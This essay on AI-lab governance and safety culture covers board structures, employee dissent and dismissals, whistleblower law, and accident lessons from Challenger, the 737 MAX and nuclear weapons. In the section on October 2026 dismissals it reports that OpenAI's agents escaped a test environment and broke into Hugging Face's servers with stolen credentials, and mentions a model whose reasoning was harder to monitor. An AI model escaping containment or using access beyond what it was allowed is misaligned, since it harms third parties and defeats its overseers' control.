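OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to give some power over the company to people who don't profit from its shares. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. To raise more money, it created a for-profit company in 2019 and capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The non-profit's board controlled this company, and the board's independent directors owned no shares in it.

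OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff. He returned within five days, and most of the directors left. The crisis had put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Money was probably one motive for the employees' threat, but many also admired Altman, and the board had given little explanation for dismissing him.

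In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Shareholders now own ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general allowed the change on conditions. On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and a committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. On paper, the committee has the veto that many responsible-AI teams lack. That veto would be tested if the committee stopped a valuable product that staff and investors wanted to sell.

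Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders, *Fortune* reported in October 2026 from documents the company filed before selling shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven founders' holding company has a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. Public shareholders who want faster releases therefore can't vote the directors out. The founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

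Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and can do so without losing control. The pledge reduces the personal reward for taking risks, but a founder with $10 billion in shares would still keep $2 billion. A founder may also want the share price to be as high as possible so that they can give more to good causes, and may find it easier to justify a risky launch if the profits will save lives. The pledges do not cover employees' shares.

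The trust has appointed directors, including Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025. Appointing directors is easier than supporting them in a fight with the founders, so these appointments are weak evidence of what would happen if the board wanted to hold back a model that the founders thought was safe. The trust's powers have no end date, but the company's rules allow those powers to be amended. The structure protects Anthropic's founders from shareholder pressure, but the result depends on their judgement. They could also use that protection to move faster if they came to believe that speed was safer.

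Neither company's structure directly affects what a manager rewards in a quarterly review. A board could approve every proposed safety policy while engineers several levels below were still promoted for meeting launch dates. To change that, directors would have to look at how the company sets targets and bonuses, and ask testers whether anyone has hinted that they should let the other side win.

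## What happens to employees who object

A company's reaction to one employee's objection can affect other employees too. If a tester's boss hints that she should give in to the engineers, she can complain, resign or keep quiet. Her colleagues will see what happens to her, and some will remember it when they have doubts of their own.

### Leaving, speaking up and staying loyal

The economist Albert Hirschman described these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice). Loyalty, in his account, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave. Loyal employees often speak up because they expect to stay and want things to improve, but they may also stay silent and hope.

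Resignations can weaken criticism inside a company if the staff who care most about safety leave first. Hirschman described a similar effect among customers of the Nigerian railways, which stayed inefficient despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railways lost the people who would have complained most. But the possibility of leaving also makes employees' complaints more effective, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who might join a rival.

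Hirschman also noticed that an organisation can tolerate dissent and still ignore it. Some officials in President Lyndon Johnson's government doubted the Vietnam War, and colleagues came to treat doubting as these officials' role. Johnson is said to have greeted one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Others could predict the doubters' objections and discount them, while the doubters felt they had done their duty and stayed in their jobs. A responsible-AI team that can warn but not stop a release could end up in the same position.

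Punishing a critic mainly affects the employees who stay, but a company can silence them without firing anyone. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 people in consulting, finance and other industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). About 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The fear they mentioned most often was being seen as troublemakers or complainers. The junior AI researcher who kept quiet about a face-swapping algorithm, so as not to be "a buzz killer", had the same worry.

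### Psychological safety

Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School defined psychological safety in 1999 as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". People in such a team can admit a mistake or question a plan without expecting their colleagues to humiliate or punish them. This differs from safety climate, because a hospital's staff may all agree that the hospital takes patient safety seriously and still be afraid to tell a surgeon that he is about to make a mistake.

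Edmondson came to the idea through a study of eight units in two hospitals, published in 1996. She expected units with better teamwork to make fewer medication errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. An observer who had not seen the error rates then visited the units and found that nurses in some of them discussed mistakes openly, while nurses in others feared blame and hid them. The better teams had probably reported a larger share of their errors, though eight units are too few to be sure.

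Amy Edmondson's 1999 study covered 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and discuss errors, and they performed better. Lance Frazier and colleagues (2017) combined results from 136 samples totaling more than 22,000 people and found that psychological safety was associated with sharing information and learning from mistakes. Most of this research is correlational, so people may speak up because they feel safe, or feel safe because they once spoke up and nothing bad happened.

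Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant (2022) showed in an experiment that managers can raise psychological safety. They randomly chose some team leaders and asked them to tell their teams about criticism the leaders had received. A year later, those teams felt safer than the others. Leaders who only asked for feedback had no such lasting effect. The experiment did not count error reports, so the evidence that psychological safety makes people report more errors still comes mostly from comparisons like Edmondson's.

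The hospital result means that a low number of internal warnings at an AI company can be a bad sign. If staff at one lab report 40 worrying test results a month and staff at another report four, the second lab may have better models, or its staff may have learned not to mention problems.

### Google and Project Maven

In March 2018, the news site Gizmodo reported that Google was supplying software for Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Within weeks, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. Google replied that the software was for "non-offensive" uses, that it only flagged images for people to review, and that it could save lives.

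In June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai said Google would continue to work with the military in other areas.

The protest had limited effects outside Google, because the Pentagon gave the work to other companies. In February 2025, Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

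In November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Two of the organisers, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, said managers then retaliated by trying to demote Stapleton and make Whittaker give up her work on AI ethics. Google denied retaliating. Both women left the company in 2019.

### Timnit Gebru's exit

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they learn from their training data. Managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google did not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed colleagues to complain about the company's treatment of women and minorities.

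In December, Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that parts of her email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He added that reviewers needed two weeks and had received the paper one day before the deadline. Members of her team replied that Google often approved papers on shorter notice.

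Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a protest letter. Pichai apologised for how the episode had made some staff doubt their place at the company, and promised a review. In February 2021, Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her emails for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru.

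Gebru's colleagues saw a well-known researcher lose her job within days of challenging a decision about a critical paper. Whether she resigned matters more to her reputation and Google's than to the lesson her colleagues could draw. The paper still came out in 2021 and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models, so the dispute spread her objections much further than ordinary publication would have. Researchers could check whether the dispute also silenced others by comparing how many critical papers Google staff submitted for approval before and after it.

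### OpenAI's contracts and departures

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. The news site Vox published the terms in May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about them and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them.

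When a contract stops employees from speaking even after they leave, outsiders cannot tell whether a researcher resigned out of fear or for a better salary, and remaining staff don't hear the reasons either.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the co-leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, left in the same month. Their team worked on preventing long-term disasters from advanced AI. Leike wrote that the company should spend much more effort on security, monitoring and safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was spreading the work across the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied that they were willing to delay releasing a model that did not yet meet their safety standard. Altman also agreed with Leike that they had a lot more to do.

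Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at the company remained by August 2024. He thought people were giving up individually rather than acting together. If the people most willing to oppose a rushed release were also the most likely to leave, those who remained would object less often, even if none of them had changed their minds.

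Not everyone left angry. Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher who resigned that October, complained that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish, but he had asked Altman to comment on a draft of his farewell post. He also thought people would take his warnings more seriously once he left the industry, because they often dismissed warnings from companies as hype.

OpenAI had also fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, that spring over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said he had earlier received an official warning for sending the board a memo about the risk of Chinese espionage (summarised by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*). OpenAI said the concerns he had raised were not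 why it fired him.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other methods have failed. Companies would find the last request hardest to accept, because the employee would decide when those methods had failed. Anonymous whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Five senators asked Altman whether staff agreements discouraged reports to regulators.

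In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said her objections were not a reason for the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

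### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI let two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. Tomek Korbak was the company's technical contact for their investigation, and Mikita Balesni also worked on it. OpenAI dismissed both of them on 1 October, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

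On 8 October the dismissed employees published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied leaking concerns about a new model, Astra, to the news site *The Information* or acting improperly in their dealings with METR. They wrote that their dismissal had made current staff "afraid to speak", and feared the company would use it to limit outside investigators' access. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the reasons each employee says OpenAI gave for the dismissal.

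Korbak said a manager had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked company secrets, which he denied. In the letter, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruitment work and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

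OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with METR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns. In an internal memo, a research leader agreed strongly with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". OpenAI has not published details of the alleged violations.

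Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that gave more details. OpenAI began looking for a leak after an article described how Astra's design improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. In September, the company's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, partly in messages set to disappear.

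Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a model safer. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them routinely. OpenAI had good reasons to worry about its secrets, especially after the recent arrest of an engineer accused of bugging one of its meeting rooms. If publishing the evidence would reveal those secrets, OpenAI could show it to an independent reviewer whom both sides accept.

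Whoever is right, other staff who don't know which message or document led to the dismissals may avoid talking to outside safety organisations altogether, even when the rules allow it. OpenAI could make this less likely by giving staff examples of what they may tell METR. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concludes more broadly that AI labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

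On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. Unlike a subpoena, their letter does not compel OpenAI to answer.

The same letter says that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to a *New York Times* report that the lawmakers cite. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. Engineers can catch an incident more easily after it has happened,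 because they know what to look for. Still, if these reports are right, acting on the employees' warning could have given the company a better chance of preventing the breach.

### When objectors change company policy

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield surveyed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers. He concluded that their successes depended on a shared culture, which helped them act together, and on the bargaining power they got from having scarce skills that companies badly wanted, though he thought they could lose both.

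Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan compared a wider range of protests in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). They divide harm reporting into three steps: someone identifies a harm, someone decides whether it needs action, and the organisation responds. Employees who identify a harm often have no say in the decision, and may protest to get one. How they justify protesting depends on their jobs. Warehouse workers can say that an algorithm controls their working day, while engineers can say that they built a system and know its faults. Engineers may therefore be better able to prove that a problem exists, but that knowledge doesn't give them the power to make managers act.

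Employees who object have more influence when their skills are scarce, because they are expensive to replace. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that each experienced researcher who resigns costs a company $3 million in recruitment and delays. Twelve resignations would cost $36 million, four times the $9 million that a Google executive gave as the value of the Maven contract. Leaked emails suggest, however, that some managers expected military work to grow far beyond that. The same resignations would cost only 3% of the $1.2 billion value of Project Nimbus, a contract Google and Amazon share to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. When employees held sit-ins against Nimbus in April 2024, Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract. Google said they had disrupted its offices, while the organisers said some had only been bystanders.

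Other differences could explain the outcomes. The Maven protesters had a specific demand and thousands of signatures, and Google had recently begun to compete for AI researchers who disliked military work. By 2024 Google had cut thousands of jobs, so staff had more reason to fear losing theirs. Gebru had thousands of supporters too, but they protested after she had gone, and Google did not have to give up a project to keep them at work.

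Employees do not always use their bargaining power to promote caution. OpenAI's staff had more of it in November 2023 than the Maven protesters did, and they used it to bring back Altman after the non-profit's board removed him. A few safety researchers have much less power than 700 colleagues who threaten to leave together. If AI agents take over more of the work at these companies, ordinary engineers may become easier to replace, which would make their threats to quit less effective.

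A public resignation can combine exit and voice. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign one of OpenAI's restrictive contracts helped to end them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and sources quoted by Semafor said his resignation was a large part of why three senators began working on a bipartisan AI safety bill (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). But Coxon left soon after the Hugging Face breach, when politicians were already worried, so his resignation might have had little effect in a quieter year.

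Staff can also put pressure on the whole industry. After the breach, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI later paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The breach itself gave the company a strong reason to pause, so it is hard to know how much the employees' letter influenced the decision.

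### Legal protection

American legal protections for private-sector whistleblowers have mostly covered employees who report that their employer broke a law. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter complained that these protections did not help its signers, because many of the dangers they feared were legal.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, partly to fill this gap, and the law took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports that the company has violated SB 53, but protects reports of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law only when they come from "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices the same danger may not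 qualify.

The danger also has to be very large. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) puts the threshold at a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that such a danger exists, but someone who expected a model to break into another company's servers might still struggle to show that the likely damage was that great.

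Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee on the investigation every month, and officers and directors at least every quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that the quarterly updates do not go to an officer or director whom the employee has accused. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Many people who test AI models or rate their answers are contractors.

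The European Union has broader rules. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Since August 2026, it has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Employees can report to their employer or straight to a public authority, and the EU's AI Office has its own anonymous reporting channel. Employees may also go public if the authorities fail to act or if the public is in imminent danger. The directive does not cover dangers that breach no EU law, and a researcher employed in San Francisco would probably find it hard to use European rules to challenge a dismissal there.

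US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without California's thresholds. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed similar protections, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

| | SB 53 (California) | EU directive and AI Act | Grassley's bill (proposed) |
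|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees; only some safety staff for dangers that break no law | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Employees; contractors too in the 2026 amendment |
| What | Violations of SB 53 and catastrophic dangers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Violations of law and substantial, specific dangers |
| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to act | Employer or public authorities; the public in some cases | Employer or government |

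The recipients listed in SB 53 do not include outside safety organisations or journalists. If an OpenAI employee told METR about a catastrophic danger, the law's special protection would not cover that conversation, even though METR might understand the problem better than the attorney general's office. Lawmakers could add approved independent evaluators to the list and require them to keep trade secrets confidential.

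Under SB 53, an employee dismissed after making a protected report must still show that the report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. Proof that she was responsible for a serious leak might meet this test, but the company would find it harder to meet if it had ignored similar leaks by other staff.

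Congress could also weaken California's rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. Whether SB 53's protections survived would depend on the final wording and on whether courts treated them as AI regulation or as employment law.

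## Culture and accidents in other dangerous industries

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, told NASA that it would be too cold to launch Challenger the next morning. Their own managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Researchers know far more about accidents in older industries than about accidents at AI companies. NASA, airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals have kept records for decades, and official inquiries have made many of their internal documents public. These industries are therefore a good place to look for evidence that an organisation's culture can make its technology more dangerous.

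### How O-ring damage became acceptable

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, with the second as a backup for the first. The designers expected a layer of putty to keep hot gas away from the rings. If gas burned through both rings, it could destroy the shuttle.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to a test in 1977, before the shuttle had flown. Thiokol had calculated that rising pressure would close the joints more tightly, but in the test they opened slightly, which could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Thiokol did not think this mattered much. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He wrote two memos about the joint, which his branch chief signed and sent to a superior in 1978 and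 1979. The commission found no reply to either.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded an O-ring in flight for the first time, by 0.053 inches | Did not report it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | The second ring might not work once a joint had opened | Listed the joint as a part with no reliable backup, then waived the rule requiring one |
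| February 1984 | Gas had eroded two more rings | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and accepted it because a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a laboratory |
| January 1985 | At 53°F (12°C), gas had blown past a first ring and heated the second | Called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable" |
| June and July 1985 | A first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas had eroded its backup | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |
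| December 1985 to January 1986 | Engineers still had no solution | Recorded the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch |

Originally, no damage to the rings was acceptable. After gas reached them, engineers calculated how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal, and that figure became the new limit. When a ring in one of the nozzle joints lost almost twice that amount, managers concluded that it had been faulty from the start and that a weak leak test had missed the fault. They relied on a stronger test to prevent a repeat.

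The stronger test forced air through the joint, which could blow holes in the putty and give hot gas a path to the rubber. Engineers had found damage in the joints between segments only once in the first nine flights. After NASA raised the test pressure, they found it on more than half of the missions. NASA and Thiokol knew the test could cause damage, but they wanted to be sure each ring could seal.

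The managers responsible for the boosters later said that someone had mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. But Thiokol had asked NASA to close it while its own engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked Brian Russell why he had drafted the request, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

On the night before Challenger's launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the forecast by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F, the lowest at which a shuttle had flown. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares the Challenger and Columbia accidents, engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to show that it was unsafe.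 They did not have the data to do so. Thiokol's managers talked separately, voted without the engineers and approved the launch. When a NASA official asked if anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. Some engineers later testified that their managers' authority had intimidated them.

### Why nobody stopped the flights

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She meant that people gradually come to accept a departure from safe practice because nothing has yet gone wrong. In an interview for Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, she said that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

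Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the warnings did not seem alarming. A damaged ring was often followed by flights with little or no damage, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. The cold weather of January 1985 was so unusual that they did not expect it to return. Later, damage became so common that it seemed normal for the boosters. NASA also depended on Congress for money and had promised frequent flights, so it was reluctant to stop flying over a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior officials relied on the project's own engineers for their information, and each review repeated the conclusion of the one below it.

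The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan rejected the comparison. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly. NASA's rules also allowed managers to waive a requirement if they recorded their reasons, so someone who followed every procedure could feel sure of having done enough.

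The commission blamed individuals more. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. This disagreement matters because NASA could replace a few managers who took a risk they knew was unacceptable, but if the managers sincerely believed the shuttle was safe, their replacements might come to believe it too.

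NASA did replace or transfer the managers, but it lost a second shuttle in 2003. A piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged its wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven people. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers who asked for photographs of the wing had to prove they needed them, which was hard to do without the photographs. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the causes of the first accident. This seems to support Vaughan, but not independently, because she largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

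Some engineers never accepted the O-ring damage, despite the culture around them. They could not stop a launch, but they did object. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management that a joint failure could kill people. That October another engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report with "HELP!" and complained that others were delaying the team working on the seals.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor led new software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS before the first crash. It was competing with a new Airbus model, and airlines would save money if their pilots could switch to the MAX without training in a simulator.

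In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the plane's crashes on production pressures, poor technical assumptions and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They also found a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). That differs from what Vaughan described at NASA, where everyone in the programme knew about the O-rings. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters, describes how Boeing argued that the flight-control software MCAS had already worked well on a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the plane had met the regulations,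 which the committee's staff took as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

Congress then ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and published its findings in 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. By then, Boeing had adopted the five-part model of a good safety culture that the panel used. But the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff, and some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. In Schein's terms, Boeing had changed its stated values but had not clearly changed what its staff assumed would happen if they spoke up.

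### The organisations that had no accident

On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol and NASA made the statistical mistake of looking only at flights on which gas had damaged the O-rings. They saw no link with temperature because damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather. The Presidential Commission included the flights without damage and found that damage had occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been only about one in 300.

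People who study only the organisations that had accidents can wrongly blame a cultural trait that is just as common in other organisations. Suppose that 100 organisations run dangerous projects, and 80 of them are always in a hurry. If four of the rushed organisations and one of the others have a serious accident, the accident rate is one in 20 in both groups, so rushing made no difference. But investigators who looked only at the five accidents would find that 80% happened at rushed organisations, and might conclude that rushing is dangerous.

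Official inquiries rarely collect data on cases without accidents. The House committee that investigated the Boeing 737 MAX crashes obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, but no committee is likely to do this for an aircraft that never crashed. Investigators also know the outcome, so they can pick out the memo that turned out to be right from thousands that did not.

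NASA's own record offers a partial comparison. It flew 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last flight and 87 between the two accidents, with much the same culture throughout, so the culture did not make an accident certain on any one flight. Vaughan also notes that NASA always stopped flying to fix problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. It was careless when the danger was ambiguous, so an inquiry into its handling of the fuel duct might have praised its culture.

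### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a good culture cannot prevent every disaster. He began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. They reduced the supply of cooling water because they believed the reactor had too much, and part of the core melted.

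Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that small failures can combine in ways nobody has foreseen, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. A nuclear reactor has both features. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people can correct a mistake in one department before it affects others. Extra safety devices can make matters worse, because they add more parts that can interact and may encourage people to run the system faster. Perrow thought the only solution for some technologies was to redesign them completely or give them up.

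A group at the University of California, Berkeley, was more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all of which did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing if something looks wrong. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem takes charge, whatever their rank. People in these organisations treat small errors as signs of larger problems and train constantly for failures that have not happened yet.

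The Berkeley researchers chose these organisations because they had good safety records, and accident inquiries study only failures, so neither compares safe organisations with unsafe ones. Organisations that had disasters may also have trained hard and listened to junior staff. Aircraft carriers also have advantages that few companies share, including generous funding and crews who practise the same operations thousands of times.

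In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons. The United States had kept thousands of them for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war. This record seemed to support the high-reliability theory, so Sagan treated the case as a difficult test for Perrow's. Many near misses even here would be strong evidence for Perrow's theory.

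He found many of them. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signaled fighters armed with nuclear missiles to take off. The pilots had heard there would be no drills during the crisis, so they thought war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

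Safety measures themselves caused some of the danger. To prevent false alarms, the Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its radar station at Thule in Greenland. If the station went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs on board. If a bomb had exploded and destroyed the station, commanders might have thought that a Soviet attack had begun.

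Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better and that the good record was partly due to luck. He also found that military organisations often learned little from near misses, because officers had reasons to play them down. La Porte replied that Sagan had exaggerated the disagreement, since the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. The dispute is hard to settle with cases because an officer stopping the planes in time can support Perrow's view, as an accident that almost happened, or the Berkeley group's, as a mistake the organisation caught.

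The two theories still lead to different decisions. If the Berkeley group is right, a company with a dangerous technology should train its staff and encourage them to report errors. If Perrow is right, those measures will delay an accident but not prevent one, and the company should also ask whether to build the technology at all. Kroll and colleagues take a middle position. They think extra safeguards can help if engineers derive them from a model of the whole system, but that removing a hazard from the design is best.

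### Do safer workplaces have better safety climates?

Studies that compare many workplaces avoid the worst of the hindsight problem because they include workplaces that had no accidents. Most use surveys of safety climate and usually report the correlation between climate scores and injuries, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means climate scores don't help predict injuries, and a negative one means workplaces with better climates tend to have fewer injuries.

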